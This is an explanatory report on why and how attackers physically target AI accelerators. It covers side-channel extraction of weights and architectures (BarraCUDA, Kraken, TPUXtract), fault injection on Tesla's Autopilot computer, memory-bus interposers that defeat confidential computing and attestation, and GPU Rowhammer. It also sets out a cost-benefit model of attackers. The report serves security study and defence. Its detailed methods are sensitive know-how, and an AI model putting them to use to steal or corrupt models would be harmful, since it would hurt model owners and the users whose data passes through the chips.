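# Why attackers target AI accelerators physically: theft, piracy, unauthorised use and disruption

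## AI accelerators and what counts as a physical attack on them

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs or trains neural networks quickly. Data centres use accelerators to run chatbots, and smaller ones are built into cars, phones, cameras and weapons. A physical attack on an accelerator measures, disturbs, alters, seizes or destroys hardware, whereas an ordinary hack uses a stolen password or a software bug. Tajik and Ganji (2020), in *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*, gave four motives for physical attacks: access to the models and data on the chip, piracy, unauthorised use of a service, and disruption.

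### What the chip computes, and where the weights sit

A neural network consists of many units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers called weights, adds up the products, adds another number called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed function. Suppose a neuron has inputs 1, 2 and 3, weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and a bias of 0.1. The products are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3, and with the bias they add up to 0.5. A common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so this neuron passes 0.5 to the next layer.

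A neural network learns its weights in training, and they determine its behaviour. Training also sets the biases, which people usually count as part of the weights. The architecture is the network's layers, their sizes and their connections. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model. An ordinary processor can do the arithmetic, but slowly. An accelerator does thousands of the multiplications involved at the same time, usually with low-precision numbers that take up less space.

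The weights of a large model are far too big for the fast buffers inside an accelerator chip, so the chip must load them in pieces. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a model with 229 billion weights on four NVIDIA B200 chips. At four bits per weight, that is roughly 115 gigabytes. When the model is not in use, its weights are stored on a disk or flash chip, in a file that the owner can encrypt. To run the model, the machine copies the weights into its main memory, then across a link into the accelerator's own memory. The chip then loads them, a piece at a time, into small buffers next to its arithmetic circuits. Asad and Grunseid note that without special protection, the weights are unencrypted in main memory and on the links while the model runs.

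How easily an attacker can get at an accelerator's own memory depends on where it sits. On many workstation cards, separate memory chips called GDDR surround the processor, and a probe can reach the wires between them. The largest data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked inside the processor's package. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, point out that this leaves no outside wiring to snoop on, which is why some researchers trust HBM as much as the chip itself. However, the weights still have to pass through main memory and the link to reach HBM.

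### Kinds of accelerator, and the two settings

The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU). It was originally designed to draw images, but it also suits neural networks because both tasks require huge numbers of similar calculations. A general-purpose processor sends the GPU its work, so the security of a model running on a GPU depends on the security of the rest of the computer.

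A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after manufacture. Most FPGAs don't store their configuration permanently. Each time they power on, they load it from a separate memory chip as a file called a bitstream, which also contains the neural network. An attacker who can read or replace the bitstream can therefore copy or replace the model.

Companies also design custom chips solely for neural networks, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), Tesla's Hardware 3 and Apple's Neural Engine. The model usually arrives as part of the device's firmware, and Tajik and Ganji conclude that its secrecy depends on how well the maker protects that firmware. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues report in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* that researchers have tested these chips much less than GPUs, and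 they list TPUs and chips built for language models among the neglected ones. A lack of published attacks on a custom chip is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

Where an accelerator is used matters at least as much as what kind of chip it is. In a data centre, walls and guards keep most attackers away from the hardware, but the machine often belongs to someone other than the model's owner, and several customers may share it. An edge device runs AI locally and is in its user's possession. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes edge devices as easy to probe and often too cheap to include much protection against tampering.

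### The families of physical attack

**Side-channel attacks** infer secrets from power use, electromagnetic emission, timing or memory traffic. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a white paper from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, describes a program that works through a secret cryptographic key bit by bit, doing one operation for every 0 and two for every 1. The extra operation changes the chip's power draw, so someone measuring the power can read off the key. Neural networks are harder to attack this way. Lee and colleagues explain that many arithmetic units run at once, so their signals overlap, and that the secret is vastly longer than a 256-bit key. Many attackers therefore settle for recovering the network's architecture.

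**Fault injection** means deliberately causing a chip to make errors. The cheaper methods work from outside the chip, using a dip in the supply voltage, a brief disturbance in the clock signal that paces the chip, or an electromagnetic pulse. These mostly disrupt the chip's timing and corrupt whatever it was computing. A laser takes more skill and equipment, but it can flip chosen bits in the chip's memory.

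**Tapping a memory bus** means listening in on the wires between a processor and its memory. The attacker may fit an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that researchers have rebuilt models by snooping on memory buses and on PCIe, the usual link between processor and GPU. An attacker who can also alter the traffic may change what the device does, according to *Data Bus Interception*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of threats to embedded devices. The related cold-boot attack relies on memory chips keeping their contents briefly after the power goes, and for longer when cold.

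A **hardware Trojan** is a malicious change to a chip during design or manufacture. It generally has a trigger, which activates on some rare event, and a payload, which then leaks data, corrupts results or drains the battery. The Trojan gets past factory tests because the triggering event is rare.

**Seizure and destruction** involve taking the hardware away or breaking it, from picking up a crashed drone to bombing a data centre. Writers on chip security often leave this family out, and they also define other categories differently. Islam and colleagues, for example, class side channels separately from physical attacks. The wider definition is better for a study of motives because an enemy who wants to stop a system may not care whether they use a laser or a missile.

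### Who can reach what

The owner of an edge device has the most freedom. Tajik and Ganji give the example of a competitor who buys a self-driving car and then has unlimited time with the accelerator inside. An owner can attach probes, disturb the power supply or chill the memory. With laboratory equipment, they can also strip the chip layer by layer and photograph its circuits. Lee and colleagues add that an attacker can buy a second, nominally identical device to practise on.

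The host is whoever runs the machine. In a cloud, this is usually a different company from the one whose model is on it. The host controls both the operating system and the building. Unless something hides the data from the host, its administrators can use software to read the weights out of main memory, without any probes.

An insider works for the host or the model's owner and has some of the same access, but acts without the employer's approval. An insider might remove a drive, plug in a device, or use the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on server boards that technicians use for remote maintenance. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, warn that this controller can give access to everything in the machine. The main deterrent is the risk of being exposed by colleagues, cameras or access logs.

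A tenant rents time on a chip that other customers also use. Tenants have no physical access to the machine and can act on it only through the code they run. Through that code, they can reach the resources they share with other customers, such as memory, caches and the power supply.

"Manufacturer" covers everyone who handles the chip before its buyer does, namely the design firm, the suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks and the factory. They can plant a Trojan in every unit or keep a copy of the secret keys that the factory writes into the chip. The buyer is unlikely to detect either one through ordinary testing.

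An armed force can take or destroy hardware openly. Once it has captured a device, it has the same physical access as an owner, and probably a better laboratory. It can do little by force to a data centre in enemy territory except destroy it, unless it also recruits an insider.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but ordinary processors compute on unencrypted numbers, which leaves data exposed while it is in use. Confidential computing reduces this exposure with hardware isolation and encryption meant to hide the data from whoever runs the machine. The program runs in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment, and the processor encrypts that area's memory with keys the host never holds.

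The customer still has to know that the sealed-off area is real. Attestation addresses this with a signed statement by a chip about what it is and what software it runs. The customer sends the machine a fresh challenge. The chip records the state of its software and signs that record, together with the challenge, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Including a fresh challenge stops a dishonest host from replaying an old statement. The customer then checks the signature and compares the record with the values expected from a healthy machine. The customer should hand over the weights only if both checks pass.

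NVIDIA introduced confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which encrypts traffic between processor and GPU. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts traffic between GPUs, and NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Rubin chips as the third generation of the technology. Asad and Grunseid found that it slowed running a well-configured model by about 1–3% and training on eight GPUs by 10–13%. They assumed the technology was secure.

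Sources disagree about how far to trust GPU confidential computing against physical attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur list among NVIDIA's goals that interposers on memory and PCIe buses should leak nothing. The Confidential Computing Consortium also counts bus monitoring among the threats to defend against, but excludes long invasive work on the chip, tampering at the factory and denial of service, which encryption cannot prevent. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer for under $1,000, when earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They used it to extract a key behind Intel's attestation from a server that passed as fully trusted. They could then run GPU work without protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. The weak point was the main processor's memory encryption, on which the GPU's protection depends.

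AMD's bulletin on the same attack, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), announced no fix because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope. A real fix requires new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for it unrealistic. The paper also stresses that the attacker must physically install the interposer on the machine. Confidential computing therefore gives considerable protection against a host's administrators when they work through software, but much less when the host is willing to open the machine.

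### Physical effects without physical access

Some attacks exploit the physical behaviour of hardware without the attacker ever coming near the machine. The best-known is Rowhammer. A memory chip stores bits in long rows, each bit as a small electric charge. When a program reads one row repeatedly at high speed, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows until a bit there flips.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a standalone GPU, an NVIDIA A6000. They got only eight bit flips in the four memory banks they attacked, but a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of image-recognition networks by 56 to 80%. The damage depends on which bit flips. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, so the neuron described earlier would output 32,768 instead of 0.5.

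That experiment had error correction switched off. NVIDIA recommended switching it on, since error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that this is not enough. With correction off, the team produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models. With it on, an A6000 still had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, each one disabling the GPU until a reset, and the team showed that an ordinary user could gain control of the system. All these flips occurred in GDDR6 memory, so they do not show how vulnerable the big chips that use HBM are.

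Rowhammer is one example of this, and an attack on shared FPGAs is another. A tenant can load a power-hungry circuit that lowers the voltage across the chip and causes errors in another tenant's neural network. Lee and colleagues also describe remote side channels, including one that reads power use through a software monitoring tool.

Remote attacks such as Rowhammer count as physical if the term covers any attack that works by disturbing or measuring hardware, as attacks with voltage dips and lasers do. They do not count if the attacker has to touch the machine. The first definition is more useful because the flaw lies in the memory cells, and a software patch can at best work around it. Access still matters because guards and fences do not stop a tenant who logs in from another country, and a successful Rowhammer attack is not evidence that anyone could get an interposer into the building.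 It is therefore sensible to call these remote physical attacks and to judge their likelihood by what a tenant can do. Stealing a password, exploiting a driver bug or training a copy of a model on its answers falls outside the definition, even when the thief is after the same model.

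## Four goals, the assets they aim at, and how to judge their plausibility

Tajik and Ganji name four motives (access, piracy, unauthorised use and disruption) but describe only three attack scenarios in detail: extracting training data, extracting the network's architecture and weights, and disrupting the network's training or output. They discuss unauthorised access only in the training data scenario. Their example is a phone that stores its owner's fingerprint or face at enrolment and compares it with that of anyone who later tries to unlock the phone. An attacker who obtains the stored record may be able to get past the check and use the owner's services.

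The two lists differ because the motives describe what an attacker wants, while the scenarios mostly describe what an attacker takes. An asset is anything on or around the accelerator that has value to its owner or to an attacker, and one asset can serve several motives. A thief may want a model's weights in order to sell copies, study the model's weaknesses or recover some of its training data. The table below therefore lists goals and assets separately. It also splits disruption into causing wrong answers and preventing answers, because the two harm the victim in different ways.

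| Goal | Asset | Property lost | Typical attacker | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models and data | Weights, architecture, training data, users' prompts | Confidentiality | Spy, dishonest host, insider | Knowledge that the owner kept secret |
| Piracy | The model or chip design as a product | Exclusivity | Competitor, counterfeiter | Sales or savings without the development cost |
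| Unauthorised use | A service, account or paid feature | Authorisation | Device owner, phone thief, barred customer | Use without payment or permission |
| Disruption through wrong results | The model's output | Integrity | Saboteur, hostile tenant, armed force | A harmful mistake by the victim's system |
| Disruption through stoppage | Working hardware and its running time | Availability | Armed force, extortionist, saboteur | A victim without the system when it matters |

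The three standard properties in computer security are confidentiality (only the right people can read a system's secrets), integrity (its results are correct) and availability (it works when people need it). The table adds exclusivity (the owner controls who may sell or run copies) and authorisation (only people with permission use the service).

A model's owner usually loses confidentiality and exclusivity together, but not always. If an intelligence service copies a foreign model and keeps the copy to itself, the model is no longer secret, but its owner loses no customers. A developer who publishes weights under a licence that forbids commercial use has already given up secrecy, but a company that sells the model anyway is still committing piracy.

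The list of assets has grown since Tajik and Ganji drew up theirs, which focused mainly on training data and trained networks. They note that stolen medical records can harm patients, and that stealing even harmless data, such as recordings for self-driving cars, saves a thief the cost of collecting it. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) adds the KV cache, the working memory in which a language model keeps the conversation so far, including the user's prompts. It also counts the chip's low-level control code as a secret. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) includes the databases from which a chatbot retrieves information. When prompts or databases are stolen, the victim may be a hospital or a law firm whose documents pass through the chip, and the model's owner may lose nothing directly.

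### How other surveys divide the attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks on predictive AI by three goals: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. "Privacy" here covers the theft of weights as well as leaks of personal data. Vassilev and colleagues explain that their field has tended to use the word where traditional security would say "confidentiality". For generative AI they add misuse, the category closest to unauthorised use.

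That scheme has no separate category for piracy. It classes model extraction as a privacy attack whether the attacker intends to sell the copy or just study it. This suits a defender, since the same defences stop both. It is less helpful for judging who is likely to attack, because only an attacker who intends to sell the copy needs customers.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI that runs on phones and other edge devices, and sorts 17 attack papers into six categories: physical, intellectual property, adversarial (fooling a model with doctored inputs), data privacy, integrity and availability. Some of these categories describe how an attack is done and others describe its aim. A side channel that leaks a model's architecture counts as physical, although its most likely use is copying the model. The review explicitly classifies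 each paper by its main technique rather than its eventual aim, so a paper that reverse-engineers a model in order to fool it goes under intellectual property. Forged licences, a clear case of unauthorised use, go under integrity.

About a quarter of the attack papers in that review concern intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers. Only one of the 17 attack papers concerns availability. These counts are a poor guide to attackers' motives, because researchers choose attacks that they can demonstrate and publish. A demonstration that smashing a phone stops it from working, for example, would not be published.

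Surveys of hardware threats tend to leave out attackers' goals. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) groups attacks by technique: Trojans, side channels, and snooping on the link between processor and GPU. Banerjee and colleagues rank attackers by access, with physical access as the strongest position, and classify each attack by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Both approaches are good for finding weaknesses, but working out which ones somebody has a reason to exploit requires knowing the goals.

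### Why an accelerator differs from a cipher chip

Engineers learned most of what they know about physical attacks from cryptographic hardware, such as the chips in bank cards. Tajik and Ganji argue that such a chip usually guards a single asset, its secret key. According to Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The attacker also needs the exact key, because a modern cipher decrypts the message to gibberish if even one bit of a 256-bit key is wrong.

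An accelerator holds several assets, including the network's architecture, so publishing the architecture would give away part of what the owner wants to protect. A neural network has far more numbers to steal than a cipher chip does, but the theft can still succeed if many of them are slightly wrong. Tajik and Ganji note that an attacker can recover somewhat inaccurate weights and still get the same output for a given input.

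How good the copy must be depends on what it is for. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish four grades:

- An exact copy has the same architecture and the same weights as the original.
- A functionally equivalent copy may have different weights but gives the same output for every possible input.
- A high-fidelity copy agrees with the original on most inputs of the kind the attacker cares about, including the inputs that the original gets wrong.
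- An accurate copy is simply good at the task. If the original mistakes a certain van for a bus, this copy is free to get it right.

Nobody can obtain an exact copy of a model just by sending it questions and reading the answers. The neuron from the previous section, for example, passes on 0.5. If we double its weights and bias, it passes on 1.0. If we also halve the weights that the next layer applies to its output, the neuron contributes exactly what it did before to the next layer, and the same holds for every other input. The two networks store different numbers but give the same answer to every question, so an attacker can't tell from the answers which numbers the model stores. For most purposes, a functionally equivalent copy is as good as an exact one.

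Queries alone are sometimes not enough to recover even a functionally equivalent network. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a family of two-layer networks in which the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the network's width. If each input can take 256 values, like a pixel in an ordinary image, a network just 30 neurons wide takes on the order of 256¹⁰ queries, or about 10²⁴. They designed these networks to be hard to recover, and they did recover some ordinary two-layer networks directly from their outputs. Their proof also assumes that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. They cite an earlier experiment in which researchers recovered a functionally equivalent network by measuring a microprocessor's power use.

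Physical access is therefore most useful to an attacker who needs a faithful copy. A competitor who wants a working product needs only accuracy, and can often get it through distillation, which trains a copy on the original's answers. A saboteur who wants to rehearse attacks needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original. Some attackers may even need the exact weights. Tajik and Ganji describe a method for finding the bits in memory that do the most damage when flipped, which requires full access to the weights. A rescaled copy would behave identically but store different bits, so an attacker who used it might target the wrong ones.

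### Final goals and steps towards them

Much of what attackers take from a chip is of little use to them by itself. An attacker's final goal is what they ultimately want from the AI system, and an instrumental goal is a step towards it. Jagielski and colleagues make this distinction for copied models. Some attackers commit theft because the model cost a lot to develop and they want it for less. Others carry out reconnaissance, copying the model to prepare a different attack, such as finding inputs that fool the original or working out whose records were in its training data.

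Mohammadi and colleagues similarly separate what a side-channel attacker extracts (the model's architecture, weights or inputs) from five later abuses: fooling the model, poisoning its training, finding out whether a given record was in the training data, reconstructing private inputs, and offering a copy as a rival service. Only the last is piracy, although all five may begin with the same measurements.

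It is more useful to define an attacker's goal as the last thing they do with or to the AI system than to trace their motive further back, because that last step is when the owner loses something that can be listed in the table. Hardly anyone wants free access to a chatbot for its own sake, and the underlying motive for most attacks is probably money, power or curiosity.

A face template is the record a phone keeps of its owner's face. If a thief steals it to log in as the owner, the final goal is unauthorised use and reading the template is a step towards it, even though the theft looks like an attack on stored data and Tajik and Ganji classify it as one. If the thief instead collects templates to sell or to identify people, the final goal is access to the data, and the thief never needs to unlock the phone.

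A stolen device key is harder to match to a single goal, because it can serve all four. Tajik and Ganji observe that on an FPGA, the model's confidentiality and integrity depend on how well the maker encrypts and authenticates the bitstream. Somebody with the right keys could read the model, load it onto counterfeit devices, switch on a feature that the customer hasn't paid for, or install an altered model that makes mistakes. A careful maker uses separate keys for these jobs, so that each key allows fewer kinds of attack. An investigator can therefore infer very little about motive from the theft of a key, and has to look at what the thief did next.

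This matters for reading the research, because *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) calls key recovery the most common use of side-channel attacks. The same guide notes that fault injection can defeat the protection that stops people from reading out a chip's memory. Fault injection is often used for disruption, but here it helps a thief who wants the device to keep working. Theft can also serve disruption, as when an army reads the model in a captured drone mainly to learn how to defeat the other drones that carry it.

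### A test of plausibility

An attack can work in a laboratory without anyone having a good reason to carry it out. The usual way to judge whether someone would have one comes from economics. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) assumes that a person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but different costs and benefits. *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* (Buldas, Laud and colleagues) applies the idea to attacks on companies. It assumes that a rational attacker never attacks at a loss and chooses the most profitable route.

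A simple version of the calculation is

U = pG − C − qL

Here U is the value of the attack to the attacker, p the chance that it succeeds, G the gain if it does, C the cost of trying, q the chance of being caught, and L the loss if caught. Buldas and colleagues use separate chances of being caught and separate penalties for attackers who succeed and attackers who fail, and the simple version merges these into q and L. A rational attacker attacks physically only if U is positive and higher than for every alternative, including legal ones such as buying a licence or training a model from scratch.

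The following example is invented. A company wants a rival's model and can steal the hardware that holds it. It puts the chance of success at 0.5, the gain at $1 million, the cost at $100,000, the chance of being caught at 0.2 and the resulting loss at $1 million. The value of the theft is then

0.5 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 − 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000

That is a profit, so the theft looks plausible on its own. But the company could also copy the model by sending it queries. The copy would be less faithful, so the gain falls to $600,000. The chance of success rises to 0.8, the cost falls to $50,000 and the chance of being caught falls to 0.1, with the same loss of $1 million:

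0.8 × $600,000 − $50,000 − 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $330,000

The company copies the model through queries, without touching the chip. If the owner gets better at blocking suspicious queries and the chance of success drops below about 58%, stealing the hardware becomes the better choice, even though nothing about the hardware has changed. Stronger software defences can therefore make physical attacks more likely.

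Buldas and colleagues give a fuller case, based on a real company but with altered figures. A competitor wants a software firm's unreleased code, and being first to market with it would be worth $6 million. Bribing a programmer has a value of −$561,000, because bribes are expensive and usually fail. Hacking the network is worth about $4,300, and burglary about $2.5 million. But the competitor still has to turn the code into a product, which costs $1 million and carries some risk that a court finds out. This reduces the value of the whole scheme to $319,000. Stolen weights are likewise worth much less to a thief who lacks the chips, staff or customers to use them.

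That case also shows that defences can change different terms of the formula. A $2 million security package that halved the burglar's chance of breaking in made the scheme unprofitable. A $1 million package that doubled the chance of detection still left the competitor with an expected profit of $219,000.

For edge devices, several terms favour the attacker. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* prices equipment for disturbing a chip's voltage at tens of dollars and up, and equipment for electromagnetic pulses at a few hundred. Skilled labour and ruined devices probably cost far more. People who take apart a car they own are also unlikely to be caught in the act, so q is small until they sell or publish something. The total gain can also exceed the value of any single use. If extracting a device key costs $100,000 and the key has three uses worth $50,000 each, no single use justifies the effort,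 but all three together do.

Attacks are also getting cheaper. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that AI agents reduce the expertise and expense that side-channel attacks require. It describes AgentSCA, a 2023 system in which a language model reads a description of the hardware, writes scripts to probe it, and improves them using statistics from each test. Software attacks are getting cheaper too. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers have concentrated on widely used systems because only those repaid the fixed cost of finding a flaw, and that agents now make smaller targets worth attacking. If both kinds of attack get cheaper by the same amount, the choice between them stays the same, but some attacks that used to lose money become profitable.

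### Where the test fails

States are the most important exception. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts them among the most capable attackers on AI systems, and warns that confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attacks by such opponents. A state may want a model for military advantage, or may want to deny one to an enemy, and neither aim has a market price. The loss from being caught may also be small if the victim's courts can't reach the attackers. Buldas and colleagues admit that terrorism does not fit their model for much the same reason, though they would put a price on most other motives, including fame among hackers.

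One remedy is to count non-monetary gains as well. FindLaw, a legal reference site, gives a version of Becker's formula in which an offender's income is monetary plus "psychic", meaning the cash value of whatever satisfaction the offence brings. But an analyst who is free to choose the psychic income can make any attack look rational after it has happened. Comparing attack routes is more reliable. A government that badly wants a set of weights will still prefer a bribed administrator to a laboratory attack if the administrator is quicker and more likely to deliver.

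The formula also treats risk too simply. A 20% chance of losing $1 million and a 2% chance of losing $10 million both subtract $200,000, yet a small firm might accept one and refuse the other. Becker mentions that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of conviction affects the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment does. If that is true of chip thieves, a camera in the server room may deter more of them than a longer prison sentence would.

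Finally, the inputs are mostly guesses. Buldas and colleagues concede this but reply that estimates to the nearest order of magnitude are often enough, since the attacker only has to know which route is best. Whether they are enough depends on how far apart the routes are. In their case, burglary beats hacking by a factor of nearly 600, so the ranking would hold even with large errors. In the invented example, the figures are $200,000 and $330,000, so a modest mistake about the chance of success would reverse the ranking.

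## Stealing models from devices the attacker holds

An accelerator is easiest to attack physically when the attacker owns the device it sits in, because they can work unobserved for as long as they like. Two of the best-known experiments on edge accelerators, BarraCUDA and TPUXtract, depended on that freedom. Both teams replaced the device's cooling with an external fan so that they could hold a probe close to the chip. One team then took measurements for ten days. Anyone who tried this in a data centre would soon be questioned. An owner can also buy another board if they ruin one.

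### What there is to take

The weights are usually the most valuable asset on the device, since a thief who has them can skip collecting data and training a model. In a conference talk, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) put the computing cost of training the 48 networks in Tesla's Autopilot at about $3.5 million, excluding data collection and engineering. Most devices carry far smaller models, but even these can be worth stealing if their makers trained them on data that nobody else has. Mohammadi and colleagues give medical records and user behaviour as examples of such data.

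The architecture is generally worth less, because many developers start from a published design, which leaves little to steal. When the design is secret, it is mainly useful as a step towards another goal, such as copying the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that used the timing of a device's cache to work out a model's architecture and image size, which made copying the model up to 5.8 times more effective than without that information.

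The value of stored user data depends on whose data it is. Car owners gain nothing by extracting their own camera recordings, but a thief, the buyer of a wreck or the other side in a lawsuit might gain a lot. A face or fingerprint template is mostly useful against the person it describes, who can't change a face or fingerprint like a password. A device key is as valuable as whatever it unlocks, which may be all of the above.

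### BarraCUDA: reading weights from a GPU's emissions

*BarraCUDA* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer of the kind built into robots and cameras. The researchers measured the electromagnetic field around the board while its GPU ran a neural network. The recording of one run is called a trace.

The attack exploits the way the chip adds up a neuron's inputs. For the neuron from the first section, with weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the chip in effect multiplies the first input by 0.5 and stores the result, then adds the second product and the third, storing the new total each time. Each stored number is a partial sum. Storing a new number changes some of the bits in a register, and the more bits change, the stronger the emission tends to be.

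Suppose the attacker knows the first input in each of several million runs. For every value the first weight could have, the attacker calculates how many bits would have changed in each run and compares these predictions with the traces. The correct value, 0.5, gives the predictions that match best. The attacker then treats the first weight as known and repeats the process for the second. There are about 35,000 possible 16-bit values between −5 and 5, the range that contains most trained weights. Recovering three weights one at a time therefore takes about 106,000 guesses, compared with about 44 trillion for guessing all three together.

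The first version of the experiment used 15 million traces, collected over ten days, on a toy network with two layers of five weights each. In the final version, published in 2025, the team attacked EfficientNet-B0, a real image-recognition design. On the Jetson Nano, they used up to 20 million traces to recover 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, roughly 0.2% of the network's total of about 5 million. On a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 weights from one layer, but not its biases or anything from the second layer. The team tested networks with random weights rather than trained ones.

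The attack by Horváth and colleagues assumes that the attacker already knows the architecture and can see the inputs. The team also practised on a second board to find out when each weight leaks. Random inputs were enough for the 16-bit weights. The 8-bit weights on the newer board are harder, because the chip usually multiplies four of them by four inputs and adds the products in a single step. The attacker then faces 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion, instead of 256. Setting three of the four inputs to zero would avoid this. That is easy in the first layer, but the inputs to deeper layers are the outputs of earlier ones, and the team left open whether the method would work there.

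Horváth and colleagues said that extracting a full model was beyond their own computing resources, though within reach of a well-funded company or state. In the 2024 talk, they estimated that extracting a network of 5 million weights would cost $50,000 to $60,000, based on five minutes of GPU time per weight. That figure isn't comparable with the $3.5 million for training Tesla's networks, because it implies a price of about 13 cents per GPU hour, while the training figure implies $50, though the GPUs may well have differed. A thief avoids the cost of data and engineering but doesn't save on computing, since the extraction would take about 417,000 GPU hours, six times the 70,000 that the same slides give for Tesla's training. The extraction cost also grows in proportion to the number of weights, so at the same rate a model with a billion of them would cost over $10 million.

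NVIDIA rated the problem as low severity and advised users to prevent physical access to secure systems. That advice is reasonable for a factory that locks up its own machines, but it doesn't help a company that sells the device to a potential attacker.

The attack now requires far fewer traces. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that do most neural network arithmetic on current GPUs, which BarraCUDA had not attacked. By modelling the power use of 32 parallel threads instead of one, it recovered all 288 weights of one layer with about 100,000 traces on average. At BarraCUDA's initial collection rate, gathering the traces would take an hour and a half instead of ten days. The target was again a small two-layer network, and the attackers again set three of every four inputs to zero.

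A thief may need to steal only part of a model. Many companies adapt a free, published model with a method called LoRA, which changes only a small set of weights, so the thief can download the rest. Kraken also reports measurements of an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, while it ran a language model with a billion weights. The card's radiation still leaked information a metre away through glass. Kraken describes this part of the work as exploratory, and it is far from reading out a language model across a room.

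### TPUXtract: recovering the architecture

BarraCUDA starts from a known architecture. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) instead targeted the architecture of models running on Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip whose internal design Google keeps secret. The attack recovered the type, size and other settings of each layer, but no weights.

Kurian and colleagues imitate the victim network one layer at a time. A layer has 5,530 possible configurations. The attacker runs these on the same device, records the emission of each, and picks the one that best matches the corresponding stretch of the victim's trace, then moves on to the next layer. Earlier attacks mostly relied on a classifier trained in advance, which fails on any design outside its training set. This method avoids that problem, but each layer takes about three hours, so a network of 63 layers takes about eight days.

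Across 18 real models, the average accuracy was 99.91%. The errors were small. In one network, the attack found 963 neurons in a layer that had 965. However, the figure doesn't fully account for the connections between layers. Modern networks often feed a layer's output forward to several later layers, and traces look the same whichever earlier layer an input came from. For layers that add their inputs, the team could work out the connections by setting the weights of individual layers to zero and watching the signal weaken. But an attacker who can do this already has a lot of control over the model. The method failed for layers that join their inputs end to end, and the team assumed that the attacker would guess those connections correctly.

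The two attacks work on different chips and neither produced a working copy, so together they don't show that an attacker can now steal a complete model. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), by a group including the BarraCUDA researchers, addresses the missing step for Jetson boards by using timing and electromagnetic emissions to tell architectures apart. According to Kurian and colleagues, that method only works if the victim's model is one the attacker already knows.

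The Edge TPU also leaks its input data. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed images from the chip's emissions as it processed them, and they identify biometric features and medical images as the data at risk. The device's owner is more likely to be the victim of this attack than the attacker. An attacker would need a probe on a clinic's scanner or an office's door camera while other people were using it, which is much harder than taking apart their own device.

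### Tesla's Autopilot computer

Researchers from the Technical University of Berlin attacked the computer behind Tesla's driver assistance and presented their work in December 2023 at a congress of the Chaos Computer Club, the German hackers' association (Chaos Computer Club, *Back in the Driver's Seat*, 2023). When the computer starts, it checks that its software comes from Tesla. The team had physical access to the board and disturbed the chip's supply voltage during startup, which gave them full control of the system. They could then extract program code, user data and several keys, including one that identifies the individual computer to Tesla's servers. They did not list the neural networks among what they extracted, but they said the protection they had broken was there to keep the code and models from competitors.

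Their stated concern was with crashes. The same protection kept outsiders from camera recordings and sensor data that could help to explain an accident. (The group had earlier broken into Tesla's entertainment system, which let them temporarily switch on paid features.)

The later attack on the next generation, Hardware 4, provides more information about the networks. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues found that nearly the same method still worked and that Tesla had added no new defence against it. They used hobbyist electronics built around a Raspberry Pi Pico, a controller board that sells for a few dollars. The main expenses were probably labour and the Autopilot computers. On the one chip they tested, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded. At 33 attempts per second, that is about one success every six seconds.

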